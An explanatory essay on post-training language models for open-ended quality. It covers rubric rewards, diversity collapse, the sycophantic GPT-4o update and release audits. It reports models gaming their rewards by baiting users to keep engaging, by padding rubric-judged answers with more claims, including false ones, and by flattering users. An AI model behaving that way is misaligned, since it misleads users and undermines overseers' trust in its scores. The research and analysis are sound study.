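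In six such pairs trained with GRPO, reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks by 3.3 to 8.2 points. On a creative writing benchmark, its effect ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 4.8, with an average gain of 1.7. Planning seems to help more with requests that have several parts than with fiction.

The gain also depends on the reward model. With a weaker one, reasoning still raised the chat average from 8.8 to 14.8, but it lowered the creative writing score from 71.2 to 63.3. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models that answered directly exploited the reward with surface features such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned first used subtler tricks, such as baiting the user to keep engaging.

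Human judges preferred the reasoning version's answers on WildBench, one of the three chat benchmarks, but the automated scores probably overstate how good these models are. The best model, which has 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on two of the chat benchmarks and on creative writing, and it seems unlikely that most readers would rank it above GPT-4o.

Bhaskar and colleagues also argue that skills learned from verifiable rewards do not generalise to open-ended tasks. They compared four models trained on mathematics with their own, and all four did worse on chat and creative writing. But three of the four had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, so they don't test verifiable rewards. The one trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, SimpleRL-Zoo, shows a different picture when set beside its base model, Qwen2.5-7B:

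| Training from Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| Mathematics, checker (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Chat, reward model, no reasoning | 48.4 | 50.7 |
| Chat, reward model, with reasoning | 54.0 | 54.0 |

The AlpacaEval result is close to that of Yin and colleagues, who found a large gain from training with a checker and a larger one from training on chat. On creative writing, the mathematics-trained model did about as well as the others. The runs were not designed to match, so small differences mean little, but mathematics training clearly improved this base model on open-ended tasks.

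The two studies' findings on prompts are also consistent. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the user requests with a random sample of Tülu 3's training prompts, many of which are mathematical, one reasoning model's average chat score fell from 35.4 to 25.5. Training on an equal mixture of chat and mathematics prompts improved both abilities.

### One curve or two

Commercial developers train much larger models on many tasks at once, and outsiders can't rerun that training with one ingredient changed. They can only compare successive releases to see whether checkable and open-ended abilities have risen together. Anthropic says in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that every ability it can measure, "including those that feel 'squishier,'" has so far followed the same curve.

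Its examples are the quality of code and success on open-ended tasks. On the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave Claude, the success rate, as judged by another Claude model, reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. The tasks were open-ended in that nobody had specified a method, but many had results that someone could check. In one, tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting and confirmed the fix, which an engineer can check far more easily than the wisdom of an essay.

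Anthropic has a better test of judgement. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to go down an unhelpful path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Models won only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, so the higher rates partly reflect the selection of moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The rise is still progress on a difficult kind of decision, though it covers only five months and relies on a judge from the same model family.

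Anthropic reports that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals. It suggests that this might change, since models once failed to explain jokes or reason about other people's beliefs and later learned to, but it says it is unclear whether today's training methods could teach models to choose goals well. It thinks a general stall in progress is unlikely, but people still set the directions of research in the scenario it considers most likely.

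Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, had already given a reason to expect two curves. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information a model can receive from each kind of training. In pretraining, every token is a small lesson. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, that result carries on average:

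information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem may take 10,000 tokens, so the model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a software task of a million tokens, it receives 3 million times less.

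Ord guesses that reinforcement learning gives models less breadth than pretraining does. Pretraining taught models about fashion and Ming dynasty politics whether or not anyone had those subjects in mind. Reinforcement learning can make a model very good at one skill, as it did with programs that play Go, but those programs couldn't play noughts and crosses. If he is right, abilities that companies can't easily reward should improve less than mathematics and code.

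He acknowledges that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit (from a rubric, for example) would supply more than one bit, and that much web text is not worth learning. The small experiments suggest another weakness in his argument. In the mathematics run of Yin and colleagues, the checker marked 60 batches of 1,024 answers, which supplied at most 61,440 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes. Yet the model gained 24 points on code, which its prompts hardly covered, and almost 26 on AlpacaEval. A tiny amount of information can improve behaviour across many subjects if pretraining has already supplied the abilities and the reward only has to bring them out.

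Ord's argument is therefore stronger for abilities a model doesn't yet have, and for models whose latent abilities earlier training has already brought out. As he would predict, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a mathematics reward barely improved its conversation.

Ord's later paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that a company must increase its reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computing power when it answers. If returns are that low even on benchmarks with right answers, relying on gains to carry over to open-ended tasks would be expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

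### Tests of judgement in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since compared checkable tasks with ones that are hard to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It also finds improvement on hard-to-score tasks, which supports Anthropic's position that these abilities are still rising.

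Models perform much worse on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones, however. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

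These results don't settle whether models improve at the same rate on open-ended tasks as on checkable ones. Performance on open-ended tasks could improve at the same rate and still lag by a year or more, in which case both Anthropic's claim about the trend and METR's finding about the level would be true. When every model fails a task, such as designing a useful evaluation, the results can't show how fast models are approaching success.

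Progress appears much faster when a judgement leads to a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. Each model decided what to try on eight research problems, and the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The main measure was how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final scores, the same models improved far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the metric, even on the same set of tasks.

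In those experiments, a model could see from the results whether it had chosen well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models without that feedback. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the benchmark kept only the comparisons they felt strongly confident about. An experienced researcher would agree with the preferred proposal in an estimated 77% of the resulting 92 pairs. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60%.

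With 92 pairs, the margin of error on 60% is about 10 points, so the model was clearly worse than the researchers but only just distinguishable from guessing. The labels are also opinions, and the researchers might share a fashionable but mistaken view of which projects are promising. The task is hard to train on because nobody will know for years which proposals would have worked.

GPT-6.2 Astra belongs to the line of models that saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but it seems to struggle in ordinary use. Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing answers that AI graders rate highly, so scores from LLM judges may miss this weakness.

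A test using a practical standard gave a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities.

Both results measure only current models, so they can't show whether this kind of judgement is improving at the same rate as mathematics and code. Finding out would require running the same tests on later models, and 92 pairs are too few to track their progress closely. Reliably detecting a rise from 60% to 70% on TASTE would take roughly 350 pairs, if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

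## Changing the training to limit the loss

The remedy depends on the cause of the loss. If open-ended answers lag because the reward carries little information about their quality, developers need a better reward. If the answers have become too alike, developers can change the training objective, the example answers or the prompts. Most of these remedies did well in their inventors' tests, but some did worse when other researchers tried them or measured something else.

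### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can use rubrics in training as well as in evaluation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them as the reward in reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge checking each answer against criteria written for that question. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counted for 0.9. The reward is:

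reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. Suppose a model writes two answers: a short, safe one that recommends 150 mEq and explains why, and a long, unsafe one that works through the patient's results and the calculation, then recommends all 780 mEq without a warning.

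| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full dose | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why a partial dose is safer | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | Half |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No | Half |
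| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The safe answer earns 2.6 of the 5.3 available points, a reward of 0.49. A strict judge gives the unsafe answer 1.7 points, or 0.32. But a lenient judge that accepts the two half-met criteria gives it 2.7 points, or 0.51, so training would favour the unsafe answer.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. In the best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, instead of the score being a sum over the criteria. The resulting model did up to 31% better than one trained on a judge's score without a rubric on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors. It did up to 7% better on a multiple-choice science test.

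Much of the benefit came from the reference answers, which don't exist for tasks like writing a short story. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, the model scored 23.9% after training with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, 32.0% when it had a rubric written without one, and 35.9% when it had a rubric based on one. A reference answer alone therefore provided about two thirds of the 12-point gain.

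### Why answers trained on rubrics grow longer

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained a similar model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They then used three leading models to check which criteria the answers actually met.

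With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose much faster than the three models' scores. Early in the medical run, all three models rejected 39%, by weight, of the credit that the judge had newly awarded, and by the end they rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about 36% of the mistakes across all runs, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole, as in the bicarbonate example. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that in runs judged by GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini, reward also rose while stronger judges' scores fell.

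A better judge did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

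Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check accuracy or the absence of a fault had 8.6%. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could mislead or ramble, so a model can raise its reward by adding material. Answers became much longer during training and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train a model on a more balanced rubric for comparison.

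The same imbalance makes some of the reported gains harder to interpret. Presence criteria carry about 76% of the weight in HealthBench, so a model that adds more to every answer may score well even if readers would prefer something shorter. The imbalance may also help explain why Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2% whether or not its training rubrics included pitfall criteria. They attribute this result to language models being poor at anticipating the mistakes that matter.

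Penalising length probably wouldn't limit the loss. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), answers of about 520 characters scored no better on average than answers of about 230. Longer answers to the same question did tend to score higher, apparently because they met more criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this in training and found that making a rubric-trained model's answers 42% shorter did not make them more appropriate. A KL penalty helped only by preventing the model from learning much.

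Grouping the separate criteria and rewriting them as larger requirements was more successful in the same paper. With equal limits on length, the resulting answers won 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science against answers from ordinary rubric training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead gives no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion, however many others it meets. The unsafe bicarbonate answer would score zero, but so would the short, safe answer, because that rubric also treats the formula as essential. This remedy therefore works only if whoever writes the rubric chooses the essential criteria well.

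### Adding criteria during training

A fixed rubric can also stop being useful as a model learns to exploit it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write fiction. The reward kept rising, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. When they trained on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100.

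Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair on each criterion. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. If it wins six on the newest criterion, and two and four on the earlier ones, its total reward is:

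0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 2/7 + 0.25 × 4/7 = 0.64

No stronger model is involved. The method relies on the model being better at choosing between two stories than at writing a good one.

Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs of stories and preferred the new model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, an automated test, the new model's win rate against the starting model was 73.9%, compared with 57.5% for training on the fixed rubric. Comparing stories under the fixed rubric, without adding criteria gradually, was enough to reach 69.6%. The gradual schedule mattered more on HealthBench, where the full method improved the score by 14.6%, the schedule without comparisons by 13.4% and the fixed rubric by 8.3%.

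The results vary more than these figures suggest. When Motwani and colleagues shuffled the order of the criteria, the win rate on another writing benchmark ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%. The method also needs a lot of judging. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so comparing each pair on each of 13 criteria eventually requires 364 comparisons per prompt.

The entropy of the model's word choices ended at 93% of its original level, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the plots stayed varied. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simpler way to vary the rubric, by leaving out criteria at random. When Motwani and colleagues tried something similar, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on FictionBench but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on the other benchmark.

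### Changing the objective

Even a perfect rubric would not prevent narrowing if the objective gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring answer. GX-Chen and colleagues address this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely under the best policy. MARA takes a good answer that the reference model often writes as an anchor, then raises the reward of rarer good answers. If an answer has the same original reward as the anchor, the increase is:

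extra reward = β · log(π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(answer))

In the earlier example, the reference model solved a problem by algebra 9% of the time and by geometry 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, geometry gets an extra reward of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, while bad answers get none. The best policy then uses the two methods equally often.

GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules. But MARA treats every answer above its quality threshold as equally desirable, so an adequate story would be as likely as a superb one. Long answers also usually have a lower probability than short ones because they contain more tokens, so the extra reward could favour length as well as originality.

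Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the answer's current probability. A right answer that the model writes 30% of the time gets a reward of 3.3, and one that it writes 10% of the time gets 10. This cancels the advantage common answers get from appearing more often in training. The answers' probabilities become proportional to their original rewards, without needing a KL penalty to prevent collapse. For fiction this could leave weak stories too likely, since a story with a score of 8 would be only twice as likely as one with a score of 4.

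Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, gives variety its own weight, α, separate from β. If the reference model writes two answers equally often and a share p of people prefer one of them, the best policy gives that answer a probability proportional to p^(1/α). In the earlier example, 62% of people preferred one ending and ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 produced it 99.3% of the time. Setting α to 0.2 lowers this to 92%, and an α of 1 reproduces the 62% split.

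The effect resembles a higher temperature, but it applies to whole answers rather than single tokens, so it is less likely to produce nonsense. Slocum and colleagues asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. At a temperature of 1.4, the output of a model trained with ordinary DPO degenerated into unrelated words and scraps of code. A model trained with Soft Preference Learning, with α twice as large as β, wrote a coherent story.

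They report a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO achieved with several sampling methods. On hard mathematics problems, 30% to 40% of the DPO model's sampled solutions were duplicates, and the new model's solutions were more varied. The doctor story is weaker evidence of variety because its plot is similar to those from ordinary DPO. In three ordinary DPO stories, a Dr. Amelia looked after an ailing father or grandmother, and in the new model's story, a Dr. Alanna learned that her mother had cancer.

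### Preferring rare good answers

Developers can also leave the objective alone and change the preference pairs. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, builds each pair as follows:

1. Sample many answers to one prompt.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Put the answers near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another.
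4. From the top group, choose the answer least like the others. This is the preferred answer.
5. From the bottom group, choose the most typical answer. This is the rejected answer.
6. Train on the pair with ordinary DPO.

Suppose a model writes six stories. Two about lighthouse keepers score 9.0 and 8.8, and one about a tax inspector scores 8.5. Two more about lighthouse keepers score 4.0 and 3.5, and one about a circus scores 3.0. Ordinary DPO would typically pair the best story with the worst, which teaches the model to prefer lighthouses to circuses. If the high-scoring and low-scoring groups each cover a quarter of the score range, DivPO uses the tax inspector story as the preferred example and one of the low-scoring lighthouse stories as the rejected one. The preferred story scores half a point less than the best story, but its idea is less common.

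Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the name Astrid to more than 10% of the people it invented. DivPO made the names, birthplaces and jobs up to 45.6% more varied than DPO did. In a second task, where the model supplied five keywords for a story but didn't write the story, DivPO increased variety by 74.6% while keeping win rates similar.

Other methods apply the same idea at different points in training. Chung and colleagues give a preference pair more weight in DPO when its preferred answer is unusual. A reinforcement learning version groups the sampled answers by meaning and gives a higher reward to good ones that differ from the rest. Its developers found that this often improved quality too, in both creative writing and competition mathematics.

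### More varied example answers

DivPO can reward only the rare answers that a model still writes. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked a post-trained Qwen3-4B ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground. Every answer was a translucent child spirit. Selecting among those ten answers could not teach the model to suggest a different kind of monster.

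The REDIPO method gets the missing ideas from the base model. For each prompt, it samples 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the post-trained one. The post-trained model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style while keeping their subject. After removing unsafe and poor answers, REDIPO pairs answers with similar reward scores and marks as preferred the one less like its nearest neighbour. It then trains the post-trained model on these pairs with DPO.

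The table shows how many different answers each model gave in ten tries on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained model | After DivPO | After REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

REDIPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap to the base model. REDIPO's own developers reported its advantage over DivPO, but the difference is large. The base model's answers alone were not enough, because when Samuel and colleagues paired the Olmo answers at random, the result was only 5.76.

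REDIPO also had drawbacks. Llama's accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4%, and Qwen's score for conversation fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. In a small check of the rewriting step, Qwen kept the base answer's topic at least partly in only 70% of cases, so rewriting lost some of the original ideas.

Chung and colleagues' method produced more variety than REDIPO on Qwen3-4B, with 6.83 different answers compared with 5.88 when both used the same creative writing prompts. But the model complied with 29.6% of harmful requests after Chung and colleagues' method, compared with 7.5% after REDIPO and 4.2% before either was applied. Chung and colleagues designed their method for creative writing, and the higher compliance rate matters less for a story generator than for a general assistant.

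Developers can also broaden the data for supervised fine-tuning. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes one such method, Spectrum Tuning, which trains on varied valid outputs. Skobelev and colleagues' results with surveys and short programs support this approach. However, broader data do not guarantee more varied outputs. Olmo 3's Instruct line ended up no more varied than its Think line, which had narrower sources.

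### Setting a target for contested questions

On a question about values, a developer may want to decide how often each view appears rather than simply increase variety. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses a target, such as an even split between individualist and collectivist advice, and training penalises the model for departing from it.

In theory, the penalty changes how often each view appears but leaves the mix of answers within each view as RLHF would have it. The best policy follows this rule:

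share of a view ∝ (its share under RLHF)^(1 − w) · (its target share)^w

Here w runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model trained with RLHF alone would give the individualist view 99% of the time, and the target is 50%. At w = 0.5 the share falls to 91%, and at w = 0.9 it falls to 61%. A weak penalty therefore only slightly offsets a strong preference in the reward.

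One LLM judge identifies the prompts that raise the issue, and another rates where each answer stands on it. Dierking and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two settings. They rewarded one side of one value scale while setting a target for another. The model learned the rewarded side, and its answers on the other scale moved closer to the target.

This evidence is preliminary and does not show that answers to any single question became more varied. The method pools ratings across prompts, so a model could meet an even target by always giving individualist advice about work and collectivist advice about family. Dierking and colleagues consider this acceptable because users as a whole would still encounter both views. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves a model's ability to take either side on request.

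### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed the method, argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but that asking for several with probabilities produces something closer to the range it learned in pretraining. In their creative writing tests, the method's output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as the output from direct requests, and more capable models benefited more.

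Verbalized Sampling works when a model defaults to a narrow range of answers, but it can't supply ideas that the model can no longer produce. Samuel and colleagues found that prompting their post-trained models for varied answers fell well short of REDIPO, though they didn't test Verbalized Sampling. The model also writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer. Someone who wants one long story has to generate several, or ask for short outlines and choose one to develop.

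### Repeated emotional arcs

Training for variety can succeed by one measure while a model's stories remain alike in ways that readers would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined how the emotions in a story rise and fall and what type of opening it has. Stories became less varied in both respects even when training included techniques designed to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged those techniques mainly by differences in wording or embeddings.

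Such measures can easily miss a repeated story structure. A story about a fisherman in Norway and one about a violinist in Lagos share few words and little subject matter, so their embeddings may be far apart even if both open with a sensory description of the morning and move from grief to quiet acceptance. A method that rewards distance between embeddings encourages the model to change the country and the job, which is easier than changing the structure.

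The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies hidden preferences in the reward. If a reward model slightly favours hopeful endings, bleak stories will more often fall below the quality threshold. DivPO would seldom choose one as the preferred answer, and MARA would seldom raise its reward. *Forty Shades of Blue*, another paper from the conference's workshops, also rewards diversity only above a quality threshold, and uses an embedding measure to report its success. A threshold is necessary to keep out nonsense, but it can also remove good stories of a kind the reward model scores too low.

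When a training method optimises a measure of variety, a higher score on that measure is therefore weak evidence that the model's stories have become more varied. Developers need at least one other measure that was not used in training, such as the share of stories with each kind of emotional arc. They should also have people read a sample of the stories that fall below the quality threshold, to check whether the reward model is rejecting bad writing or just unhappy endings.

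## Using the measurements to decide on a release

After taking these measurements, a developer has to decide whether to release the model, usually when some scores have risen and others have fallen. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, based on good scores. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

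OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

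An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.9 points above. The two answers score equally overall when the thumbs signal has 25% of the total weight. At 15% the candid answer scores higher, and at 30% the flattering one does. Two changes that each shift 15% of the weight towards pleasing users would therefore pass when tested separately, but combining them would favour the flattering answer. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures, so the real weights are unknown.

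Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured flattery.

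OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a flattering model will do well on all three among users who enjoy flattery. The new reward signal came from the same kind of feedback, so the test would miss the same faults as the training. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or on a list of known faults.

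OpenAI then promised to treat faults in behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality problems, as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding flattery tests to its release process, gave hands-on testing more weight and said it would publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI reported less flattery and better writing in its GPT-5 system card that August. Heilig found that LLM judges praised GPT-5's incoherent prose, so the reliability of the claim of better writing depends heavily on who judged the writing.

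Benchmark scores and testers' experience differed again in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 62 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Keverenge reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, nevertheless found the model unstable and odd, and that other early testers described unproductive loops and tasks abandoned early. OpenAI also changed the model at the last minute, and audit results from before such changes apply to a version that nobody will use.

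### What labs publish about open-ended quality

Labs describe new models in system cards, long documents that deal mainly with safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages. Its coding results are detailed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990 attempts, with a standard error of no more than 2 points. Anthropic also explains that the model scores lower on another coding test when it works harder because it makes small changes that nobody requested. For mathematics, Anthropic reports a score of 91.3% on 49 research-level problems and warns that the training data may include some of the source papers.

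Writing gets much less space. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, another Claude model judged the new one on several dozen traits. One of these is "creative mastery", which Anthropic defines only as "high-quality creative output". Anthropic charts the score but does not discuss it in the accompanying text. The judge scored nearly every session on every trait, so the creativity score comes partly from sessions that had little to do with creative work. The judge also found that the new model flattered users less than its predecessors did, and scored it worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and humour. Anthropic cautions that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

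The card's contents list has no heading for writing quality, variety or calibration, though some of its tests are related. One measures "behavior consistency", which is whether the model acts the same way when a scenario repeats. That is desirable in a model's conduct but would be a fault in a set of ten short stories. In another test, Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice, so it asked the model to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, 1% of the time. The model should have done so about 40 times in 4,000 samples, but without outside help it never did. The result also suggests that the model cannot easily vary its behaviour on request.

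The test that comes closest to measuring calibration is a set of factual questions that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A model raises its expected score by guessing whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its total score was about the same. These results show how readily Mythos 5.1 guesses, but not how well calibrated it is.

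OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) handles answer length well. OpenAI warns that developers can raise scores on HealthBench, the set of health conversations, by making answers longer, and it publishes scores with and without a correction for length. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5 before the correction (55.6 against 58.4) and slightly above it afterwards (57.0 against 56.5). The card also covers emotional reliance and factual errors that users had reported, but its sections on health, hallucinations and alignment contain no scores for flattery, prose or variety.

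A lab may have measured something even if it published no score for it. OpenAI mentions internal tests of chat and personality in its account of the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic ran A/B tests of Mythos 5.1 before its release. Both companies may know a good deal about their models' prose. But outsiders can rarely check a claim about writing against published results and error margins, as they can with a claim about coding.

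### A worked audit

All the numbers in this audit are invented. A developer compares a new model with the previous one using five sets of tests:

- 500 mathematics and coding problems, with 64 attempts at each.
- 2,000 everyday requests, for which an LLM judge that the developer has checked against people compares the two models' answers.
- 300 requests for fiction or advice, for which an expert chooses between the two answers.
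- 100 creative prompts, with 20 answers to each.
- 200 tests of steerability, which a model passes only if it can follow two opposite instructions, such as writing a hopeful ending and a bleak one.

| Measure | Previous model | New model | Change, with 95% margin | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 62.0% | 70.0% | +8.0 ± 2.2 points | Yes |
| pass@64 | 91.0% | 88.0% | −3.0 ± 2.3 points | Yes |
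| Raw win rate | 50% | 56.0% | +6.0 ± 2.2 points | Yes |
| Length-corrected win rate | 50% | 51.0% | +1.0 ± 2.4 points | No |
| Expert preference | 50% | 43.0% | −7.0 ± 5.6 points | Yes |
| Distinct good answers in 20 | 8.1 | 5.9 | −2.2 ± 0.6 | Yes |
| Steerability | 88.0% | 86.0% | −2.0 ± 4.8 points | No |

The 50% in three of the rows is what the previous model would score against itself.

Because both models attempt the same problems, the developer can calculate some margins from the problems on which they differ. Within 64 attempts, the new model solved 10 problems that the previous one did not, and failed 25 that the previous one had solved. With g gains, l losses and n problems, the margin is:

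margin = 1.96 × √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

The margin for these numbers is 2.3 points. If the developer treated the results as two unrelated samples, the margin would be 3.8 points, and the 3-point loss would look like noise.

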